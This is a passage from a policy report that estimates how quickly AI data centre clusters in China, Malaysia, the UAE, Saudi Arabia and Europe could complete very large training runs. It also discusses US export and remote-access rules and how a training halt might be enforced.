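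At 30% utilisation, no measured site in China can now reach the lowest threshold in 100 days. VNET's campus would need about 48% utilisation to do so. Given nine months at 30%, VNET's campus and Horinger could both reach that threshold, but neither could complete a 10^27 run. Crashes would make these runs take longer. If a cluster made progress only 75% of the time, the highest share that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for Ascend, reaching the lowest threshold would take VNET's campus about seven months and Horinger more than ten.

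By 2028 a single site should be able to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. VNET's expanded campus could do so in about 100 days, or just over eight months if it made progress only 40% of the time. The United States could not prevent this by halting training on hardware it controls, because the chips are Huawei's and the site is in China.

A 10^28 run would still be out of reach. It would take VNET's expanded campus nearly three years, and even a million 950DTs in Envision's building would need about 13 months. To finish in nine months, a site would need about 1.4 million 950DTs. That is over 70% of the computing capacity Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce annually by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and one customer would have to install all of it at one site.

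## Clusters in Malaysia and who uses them

Malaysia has a much larger AI data centre than any measured in China. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has Nvidia chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s and 473 MW of IT power. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably its main user, although US export rules would normally prevent a Chinese company from owning the chips. Since 19 November 2026, operators have also needed a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power from such chips to Chinese companies.

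### The Nusajaya campus

The estimate covers ten buildings by DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company. Two hold about 34,000 H100e, probably as H100s. The other eight probably hold B300s, about 220,000 of them based on their share of the total.

Nusajaya has 4.7 times the estimated capacity of VNET's campus at Ulanqab, the largest measured site in China, and would still be larger after VNET's planned expansion to 388,000 H100e. Nusajaya has about a third as much computing capacity as all the AI chips in China combined. Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest American site, is about 30% bigger than Nusajaya.

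Just over half of Nusajaya's capacity is projected. In April 2026 the last four buildings still had construction work at the edges, and Epoch AI assumed DayOne would need six months to finish them and bring them to full capacity. Without those four buildings, the campus would have 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI also partly inferred the chip types.

A developer with the whole campus could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 33 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Three of the four newest buildings would be enough to do it in 100 days. A less well-tuned run would take much longer. If each B300 averaged 470 trillion useful operations per second, as in the Beam pretraining run, 220,000 of them would need 112 days. Even at 30% utilisation, a 10^28 FLOP run would take the whole campus about 11 months, longer than Epoch AI's nine-month economic limit.

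### Who owns and uses the chips

Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. DayOne is unlikely to own them, since it rents out space, power and cooling on 10- to 15-year contracts and customers install their own servers (杨, 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*).

The strongest evidence about the users comes from DayOne's application to list on Nasdaq, which shows that one unnamed customer provided nearly 70% of its revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026. 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) reports that The Information, a technology news site, identified this customer as ByteDance. DayOne started in 2022 as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data centre company that still owns 19.4% of it.

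The revenue figure, however, covers DayOne's business in ten markets, not just Nusajaya. The campus had only about 50 MW running until January 2026 and 240 MW for the rest of that period, so the figure is weak evidence about who uses the buildings that opened later. By September 2026, ByteDance had reserved 838 MW at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, which 杨 says is for video and e-commerce. Both use AI to recommend content and products but also need many ordinary servers.

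ByteDance could not have installed its own B300s unless the exporter had a US licence. Since November 2023, exporters have needed one to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips go to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. If ByteDance occupies most of Nusajaya, either another company owns the B300s, or the buildings hold weaker hardware and Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

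Oracle is a plausible owner. It is DayOne's second-largest customer, accounting for about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis has identified ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Oracle and ByteDance's biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100e. That is close to the estimate for Nusajaya, but *Malaysia's data center boom* (Nikkei Asia) places the two companies' construction at Sedenak Tech Park, elsewhere in Johor. They may have chips at both sites, or the similar totals may be a coincidence.

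DayOne's *Our Markets* lists a second Johor campus, at Kempas Tech Park. DayOne had 390 MW in service across the state at the end of January 2026. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya leaves about 150 MW for Kempas and three older Nusajaya buildings that the estimate excludes. If Kempas had all 150 MW and used it for B300s, it would have about 195,000 H100e, just enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. Its actual capacity in January was probably far lower, since Epoch AI attributes the vast majority of the 390 MW to Nusajaya.

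### How offshore renting works

ByteDance's deal with Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, follows the usual arrangement. Aolani was to buy 500 Nvidia GB200 racks, with 36,000 chips in total, from the server maker Aivres. It would own and operate them in Malaysia and lease them to ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it was unclear who would pay for the rest. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips or have any claim to them, The Decoder reports. Nvidia said the export rules were designed to allow such clouds.

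The customer's engineers can stay in China. They send the training data and code to the data centre, start the run over an ordinary network connection, monitor its progress and download the finished model. The weights of a ten-trillion-parameter model fill about 10 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in just over two hours.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented clusters for large-scale training, because of the communication delay. A reader replied that the delay should not matter and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger, because the chips exchange intermediate results inside the cluster, and only instructions, data and saved copies of the model have to cross the border. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used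 Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest large language models.

### Other sites in Southeast Asia and Japan

Apart from Nusajaya, the clusters with reported chip counts are much smaller. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ByteDance has considered a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. The table assumes 8-bit training at 30% utilisation and counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

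| Cluster | Chip owner | User | H100e | Days for 5 × 10^26 | Days for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | Probably ByteDance, at least in part | 584,000 | 17 | 33 |
| Aolani, Malaysia (planned size) | Aolani | ByteDance | 90,000 | 108 | 217 |
| Tencent's deal, Japan | Japanese cloud provider | Tencent | 37,500 | 260 | 520 |
| Indonesia (under consideration) | Not reported | ByteDance | 17,500 | 557 | 1,114 |

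At its planned size, Aolani's cluster could nearly repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days, using about 75 MW. Tencent's 15,000 chips would take almost nine months, if they are all at one site.

Other Malaysian sites have known Chinese customers but no published chip counts. Bridge Data Centres serves ByteDance, and Digital Halo serves Alibaba. DayOne has not said how much of ByteDance's 838 MW reservation is in Thailand or what hardware it will hold, so the reservation is weak evidence of a large training cluster there.

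### How much computing Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented computing outside China is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigns a range of sizes to each known overseas project, adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and news reports, and applies a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It combines these figures in a simulation like the one for smuggled chips. The largest source of uncertainty is the ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor.

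*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper limit is the amount that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, leaving about 16 million. He then subtracts the computing power that American frontier labs use at cloud companies, which leaves 11 million, and reduces this to 9 million after a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers. The lower limit is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. King considers the lower figure more likely if those reports are accurate.

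The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on the same press reports. A separate ChinaTalk analysis estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and serve their models, including chips in China. That matches the total from the first method and leaves about 1 million H100e for rentals, although ChinaTalk warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

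A million H100e on one network could complete a 10^28 FLOP run in about 195 days, but the million that Chinese companies rent are spread across many owners and locations. They also serve users, who would lose service if all of them went to one run. The capacity at Nusajaya therefore matters more for a frontier run than the total rented capacity.

### The US rule of November 2026

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy.

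The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap with two licence requirements. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files reports. An American owner such as Oracle is exempt from the second requirement but still needs a licence if it buys the chips for ByteDance.

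The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or a little more than four GB200 racks. Completing a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days needs about 130 times the threshold. Splitting the run across several sites would not avoid the rule, because it adds together the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

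Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs more American chips but less so to one that already has all it wants.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be a larger gap. ByteDance can use the same chips to choose videos or to train a language model, and an outsider cannot tell which from the building or its power consumption. The rule requires a licence when exempt chips move to restricted work, but the US government could enforce this only if it learned of the change.

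The rule could still be revised. Commerce issued it without the usual advance notice and comment, but is taking comments until 19 January (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Congress could give the restrictions a firmer basis. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

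### Malaysia's permits and enforcement

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The permit controls where the chips go, so it can help stop smuggling but does not prevent a Chinese company from using chips that stay in Johor. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that the country would not let itself "be used to get around export controls". At the time, the ministry was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia.

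US enforcement has been slow in the best-known case. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting some of the chips to China. Tang reports that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation.

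Within days, the new rule led banks and funds to delay or reconsider four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's coverage. The largest was a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, and another was a $480 million loan for Aolani. Nobody has reported a cancelled deal, but bankers in Singapore expect financing for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. The rule is therefore already holding back new clusters, though the chips at Nusajaya can keep working.

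### How quickly a Chinese developer could lose access

If the leading US labs stopped voluntarily, nothing would change at Nusajaya at first. A Chinese developer that already had the whole campus and a model ready to train could complete two 10^27 FLOP runs between early December and the February deadline. After that, it would need a licence from Commerce to keep its access. President Trump has stressed his good relationship with China, so approval is possible, though it would defeat much of the rule's purpose. Developers with no Chinese parent would not face the restriction on remote access, but they would have to persuade the current customers to give up their capacity.

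If Oracle or another American company owns the chips on the campus, the US government could order it to halt the training run, and the company could close the developer's accounts within hours. If the owner is Singaporean, as Aolani is, the halt would not cover its chips, and the US government would have to rely on the remote-access rule and pressure on the owner.

In a halt with a cut-off, a foreign owner could defy Washington and keep its existing machines running. A one-month run could probably finish before a lack of spare parts became a serious problem. An 11-month run of 10^28 FLOP would be much more exposed to equipment failures and to closure by the governments of Malaysia and Singapore. Both governments have a reason to close the site, because countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter controls on chips under the new rule.

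A developer that lost access partway through a training run would still have the last copy of the model it had downloaded, and could try to finish the run in China. If 30% of a 10^27 FLOP run remained, finishing it at VNET's Ulanqab campus would take about 95 days at 30% utilisation, plus the time to adapt the training software to Huawei's chips.

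## Clusters in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates is building a cluster that could complete a 10^28 FLOP training run in about 100 days, faster than any single American site can today. Its first 200 MW are due in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Saudi Arabia has plans of similar size, but most are still agreements or in early construction, and its known chip approvals cover only a small fraction of the chips it has announced.

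### Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW data centre within a planned 5 GW campus and calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States.

The project is led by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. Its subsidiary Khazna is constructing the buildings. Khazna has more than 70% of the national data centre market, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. The other partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. When they announced the cluster, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

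Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will hold 253,000 H100 equivalents on 200 MW of IT power, which would take about 101,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A developer using all of them could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 77 days. The full 1 GW cluster would hold about 2.02 million H100 equivalents, eight times the capacity on five times the power, because the later buildings would get newer chips.

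No public report confirms that any of this is running. Epoch AI's date for the first 200 MW, 1 December 2026, is a projection. Its latest satellite image of the site, from 16 November 2025, is more than a year old and shows two partly constructed buildings. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing them with a similar Khazna building in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster.

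In September 2026, Khazna said it was on track to deliver the 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. An earlier target was the third quarter, according to Informa Connect. On 17 November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* still described the first phase as due that year. Even if the buildings have opened since, the chips may take longer to arrive and start working as one cluster.

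Epoch AI's date for the full gigawatt, a median estimate of January 2028, is less certain. By November 2025, it had seen no construction beyond the first two buildings. Starting eight more at once in December 2025 could have brought the site to 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027, but the median estimate assumes that Khazna staggers the work.

### The wider campus, Ajman and Microsoft

An analyst told The National (2025) that the complete 5 GW campus could host about 2.5 million chips. That many Blackwells would equal about 6.3 million H100e, slightly more than the five leading US labs had in total at the end of 2025. But only the first gigawatt has a published construction timetable, and the UAE is now reconsidering where to put the rest.

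The Ajman site is much smaller, with 20 data halls of 5 MW of IT power each, according to S&P Global (2025). With the same computing power per megawatt as Stargate UAE's first phase, its 100 MW would support about 126,000 H100e. Microsoft is the main tenant, and the first phase is due in December 2026, according to Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*. Epoch AI says the site is more than a year late. FAS compared Khazna's announcements about Ajman with satellite images and found inconsistencies, which is a reason for caution about the company's assurances on Abu Dhabi.

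Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Introl's *The Middle East's trillion-dollar bet on AI infrastructure* breaks this down into $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, more than $4.6 billion for data centres and $1.2 billion for local operating costs through 2025, and $7.9 billion after that. The plan includes 200 MW of new capacity with Khazna by the end of 2026, and Ajman may account for half of it.

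Microsoft is also the only company to have given a useful figure for chips already in the country. In November 2025 it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more as GB300s. Together these equal roughly 26,000 H100e by rated speed. That is about a tenth of what 200 MW could support, and Microsoft also has to serve cloud customers with these chips.

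### How many chips each country can buy

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the G42 approval followed months of deliberation. At 2.5 H100e per chip, each allocation is worth about 87,500 H100e. If networked together, the chips in one allocation could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 111 days. They would fill only about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

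The two countries' positions then diverged. On 10 July 2026, the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE government, G42 and G42's cloud unit, Core42, to obtain advanced chips without a licence. The rule also covers eight American companies operating in the country, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, and sets no limit on quantity (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), so Humain still depends on individual approvals.

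The July rule makes Epoch AI's 2028 date for the full gigawatt much more plausible. Earlier reports had suggested that G42 and Oracle could acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At about 3.1 kW per chip, the figure implied by Humain's latest order, the remaining 800 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 257,000 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to acquire under such a cap. But the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies or apply again. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies.

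American analysts disagree about how these sales affect US computing capacity. McGuire, whom Eastland and King quote, expects them to worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States and slow construction there. He also fears that China could gain access to the hardware, although the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for the chips. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, argued that the Gulf deals would strengthen the US supply of computing power. McGuire's point about scarcity is hard to dispute while chip makers sell everything they produce. Patel and colleagues could still be right about access, since OpenAI is the intended user of the first gigawatt of computing capacity in the UAE. If the US government imposed a halt, the location of those chips would matter more than it does now.

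### Humain's plans and its construction sites

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025. The company aims to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The whole kingdom had 467 MW of data centre capacity of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites.

Humain's first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were to have about 100 MW each and open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Informa Connect. Humain says its programme is on schedule, but there is no public figure for the AI chips running at either site. Two other projects are at an earlier stage:

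- At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- In Riyadh, Humain was seeking a contractor in October for another 100 MW facility, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the construction contract at about $1 billion.

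The largest single cluster Humain plans is a data centre of at least 500 MW for xAI, now SpaceXAI. It would be the lab's first major computing site outside the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. If it had as much compute per megawatt as Stargate UAE's first phase, it would hold about 630,000 H100e, slightly more than Nusajaya in Malaysia. Humain and xAI have signed only a framework agreement and did not disclose a location when they announced it.

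Humain also has a joint venture with AMD and Cisco that aims for 1 GW by 2030, according to Saudi Compute, a website that tracks the kingdom's AI projects. Amazon, another partner, has promised up to 50 MW by 2028, which is too little to complete even a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days on GB200s.

The gap between Humain's plans and its hardware is clearest with Nvidia. In November 2025 Humain announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. The 35,000 that Commerce approved that month are 6% of that total. In October 2026 it announced an expansion of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation of the current Blackwell Ultra generation would begin in the fourth quarter and that the next generation, Vera Rubin, would follow in 2027. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 MW, according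 to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The remaining 34 MW would hold about 11,000 chips.

The table separates what each company has announced from what it is known to have.

| Buyer | Announced | Approved | Delivered | Running, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, for Stargate UAE | 1 GW, about 2.02 million H100e | 35,000 GB300s (November 2025); no licence needed since July 2026 | No public total | None confirmed |
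| Microsoft, UAE | 200 MW more by the end of 2026 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s (disclosed November 2025); no licence needed since July 2026 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 | At least the chips already delivered, if still in service |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips | 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) | No public total | No public figure |
| xAI and Humain | At least 500 MW | No separate approval announced | None reported | None reported |

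The next table shows what the main clusters could do if their owners completed them and gave one developer all the hardware. It assumes 8-bit training at 30% utilisation. The figures for Ajman and the xAI site use the chip density of Stargate UAE's first phase. The figures for Humain's order treat every chip as a Blackwell on one network, although some will be faster and the chips may go to several sites.

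| Cluster | H100e | Days for 5 × 10^26 | Days for 10^27 | Days for 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's October 2026 order | 67,500 | 144 | 289 | 2,888 |
| Ajman | 126,000 | 77 | 154 | 1,541 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 39 | 77 | 771 |
| xAI and Humain, 500 MW | 630,000 | 15 | 31 | 308 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 2,021,000 | 5 | 10 | 96 |

### Money, power and water

Both governments can finance data centres on a scale that few private companies outside the United States can match. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion. In July 2026 alone, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, according to Fattah and colleagues. Saudi Arabia is more financially constrained. The Public Investment Fund has about $900 billion but has told the companies it owns to rely less on its money, so Humain is trying to raise $2.5 billion from other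 investors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The Gulf also benefits from cheap natural gas, strong sunlight and empty land. State-backed companies control much of the land, power supply and construction, which helps projects favoured by the state move quickly. Land clearing for Stargate UAE began in June 2025, so if it opens in December 2026, 200 MW of capacity will have taken about 18 months to build.

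However, generating enough electricity is easier than delivering it to a particular site. At full capacity, the 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, a state infrastructure fund signed two loans to Humain in November 2026. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that need about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) takes the loans as a sign that grid connections are becoming the main bottleneck. The loans show that Humain is preparing for much larger sites, but 25 MW would power only about 8,000 chips if each used as much as those in its October order.

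Heat raises a site's power bill because chillers use more electricity in a Gulf summer, when the air outside is often above 40°C. The site also needs enough cooling capacity for its hottest days. Evaporative cooling would save electricity but consume fresh water, much of which the Gulf states have to make from seawater. Both governments have enough energy and money to afford these costs, but neither country can make advanced AI chips or quickly buy the ability to do so.

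### What Gulf developers have trained

Gulf developers have trained their own language models, but every documented run through the end of 2025 used less than 1% of 10^27 FLOP. One of the largest was Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud.

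G42's and MBZUAI's models were smaller. MBZUAI is an Abu Dhabi university that specialises in AI. The two worked with the American chip company Cerebras on Jais, an Arabic and English model. The first version, from 2023, had 13 billion parameters and was trained with about 3 × 10^22 FLOP on a Cerebras machine in California. MBZUAI also helped train K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from 2024, with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, MBZUAI and G42 started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained.

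Humain's main model in 2025 was ALLaM 34B, which has 34 billion parameters and powers an Arabic chatbot. Even if Humain had trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the run would have used only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Stargate UAE's first phase could repeat Falcon 180B's training run in about seven hours at 30% utilisation. A Gulf developer would find it harder to keep 100,000 chips working on one model for months, which the Falcon and Jais runs did not test. Those runs also relied on American companies' machines. If OpenAI stopped using the Abu Dhabi cluster, its most likely user would be another foreign developer, because the UAE would have little local experience of frontier training.

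### War damage and revised plans

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Satellite images from July showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain, after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

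None of the reported damage was to Stargate UAE, but Iran has named it as a possible target. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site, whose location was not public at the time. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has also been attacked.

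Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5 GW campus. The first phase, Stargate UAE's 1 GW, would go ahead with some added protection. The remaining 4 GW would probably be split among several locations around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or dates, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. A security company told Fattah and colleagues that measures such as perimeter walls and server protection add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre.

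The war has had little visible effect on the first phase's schedule. The target date moved from the third to the fourth quarter of 2026, but nobody has publicly attributed the change to the fighting, and Ajman was already running late for other reasons. The war may affect foreign customers more. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, though it says it is making good progress in the UAE. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, expects American cloud companies to spread their risk across regions and warns that Gulf projects without long-term commitments from them could end up with "empty servers".

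Spreading out the UAE's 5 GW campus would make it harder to destroy but less useful for a single training run. If the UAE kept the first gigawatt at one site, that site would still have enough chips for a 10^28 FLOP run. A developer who also wanted to use the other 4 GW for the same model would have to train across several sites.

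## Clusters in France, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe

Europe's best-documented AI clusters are too small to complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run, about the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days. Companies are building or planning much larger clusters in Norway, Portugal and France, and Microsoft is the main customer for those in Norway and Portugal. The European Union wants to subsidise five "gigafactories" for frontier training, but Mistral, in Paris, is the only European developer that might use all of one's capacity.

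### The machines running today

One of the largest running clusters is in southern Norway. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that the cluster has 42 MW of power and 51,000 H100e of Nvidia B200s, which have been running since about July 2025. The owner, CoreWeave, is an American neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips. OpenAI may be the user, but Epoch AI marks that as speculative.

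The Dutch neocloud Nebius owns a site at Mäntsälä, Finland, that may be slightly bigger. *Built for Purpose?*, a 2025 study by Hess and Sieker for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank interface, lists it at 60,000 H100e and 75 MW, but groups running capacity with capacity under construction.

The public machines are smaller. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s. Each pairs an ordinary processor with an AI chip as fast as an H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100e. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 of the same chips. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 13 months on all of JUPITER or almost five years on all of Isambard-AI. Many research projects share each machine, so a government would have to suspend that work to free either one for a single model.

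### Narvik: from OpenAI to Microsoft

The site at Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, began as Stargate Norway. In July 2025 the London-based neocloud Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it with OpenAI as the main customer, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). They aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, BusinessCloud reports.

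Microsoft has since become the main customer. Nscale (2026) announced in April that it would install more than 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips for Microsoft at Narvik in 2027. In September, Fenstad (2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, so it could still use the site. Both companies are American, so a US government halt would probably apply there even though a British company owns the chips.

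Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100e on 92 MW of IT power by the end of 2026. That is about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,200 at CoreWeave's Norwegian site. With B200s, the same 92 MW would support about 112,000 H100e.

The projection makes sense only if the chips are Rubins. Dividing the site's projected speed, 5.25 × 10^20 operations per second, by 30,000 chips gives 1.75 × 10^16 per chip, or 8.8 H100e. Power is about 3.1 kW per chip, the same as in Humain's latest order in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI's figure therefore appears to be for the Microsoft order of 30,000 Rubins, fully installed.

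The date is much less convincing than the size because Nscale promised the Rubin GPUs for 2027. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) also expected the first Narvik data centre to be ready in 2027. Epoch AI saw no building in operation in satellite images from 5 July, though the cooling equipment on the first building looked complete.

The power figure also looks high for two buildings. Epoch AI expects Buildings 1 and 2 to provide the full 92 MW by the end of December. But Fenstad reports that the contractor, HENT, is constructing three buildings with a combined 100 MW and plans to finish in 2027. One of the buildings is 25 MW. If the other two are equal in size, no two buildings together exceed 75 MW. Epoch AI last updated its page in August, before news of that contract.

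Some capacity could still open this year. According to Nscale, the company that will run the site was due to begin operations in 2026. Nscale has also switched on its first Rubin servers but did not name their location, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72*. Narvik will probably reach 265,000 H100e in 2027 and could then complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 74 days.

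That would be about as much computing capacity as OpenAI originally planned, since 100,000 Blackwells equal roughly 250,000 H100e. An earlier Microsoft contract in Norway covers 52,000 chips, according to the investment research firm Sacra. If those chips are Blackwells for Narvik, they would add another 130,000 H100e.

Banks have committed $790 million to a first stage of 108 MW at Nscale's data center in Norway, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). The deal allows for a second $790 million to add 115 MW, but Nscale describes that money as uncommitted. Epoch AI puts the full cost of 92 MW at $3.5 billion, most of it for chips and other hardware, so the bank loan covers less than a quarter of the cost. The site's advantage is hydropower at 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe.

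### Nscale's other sites and its ability to pay for them

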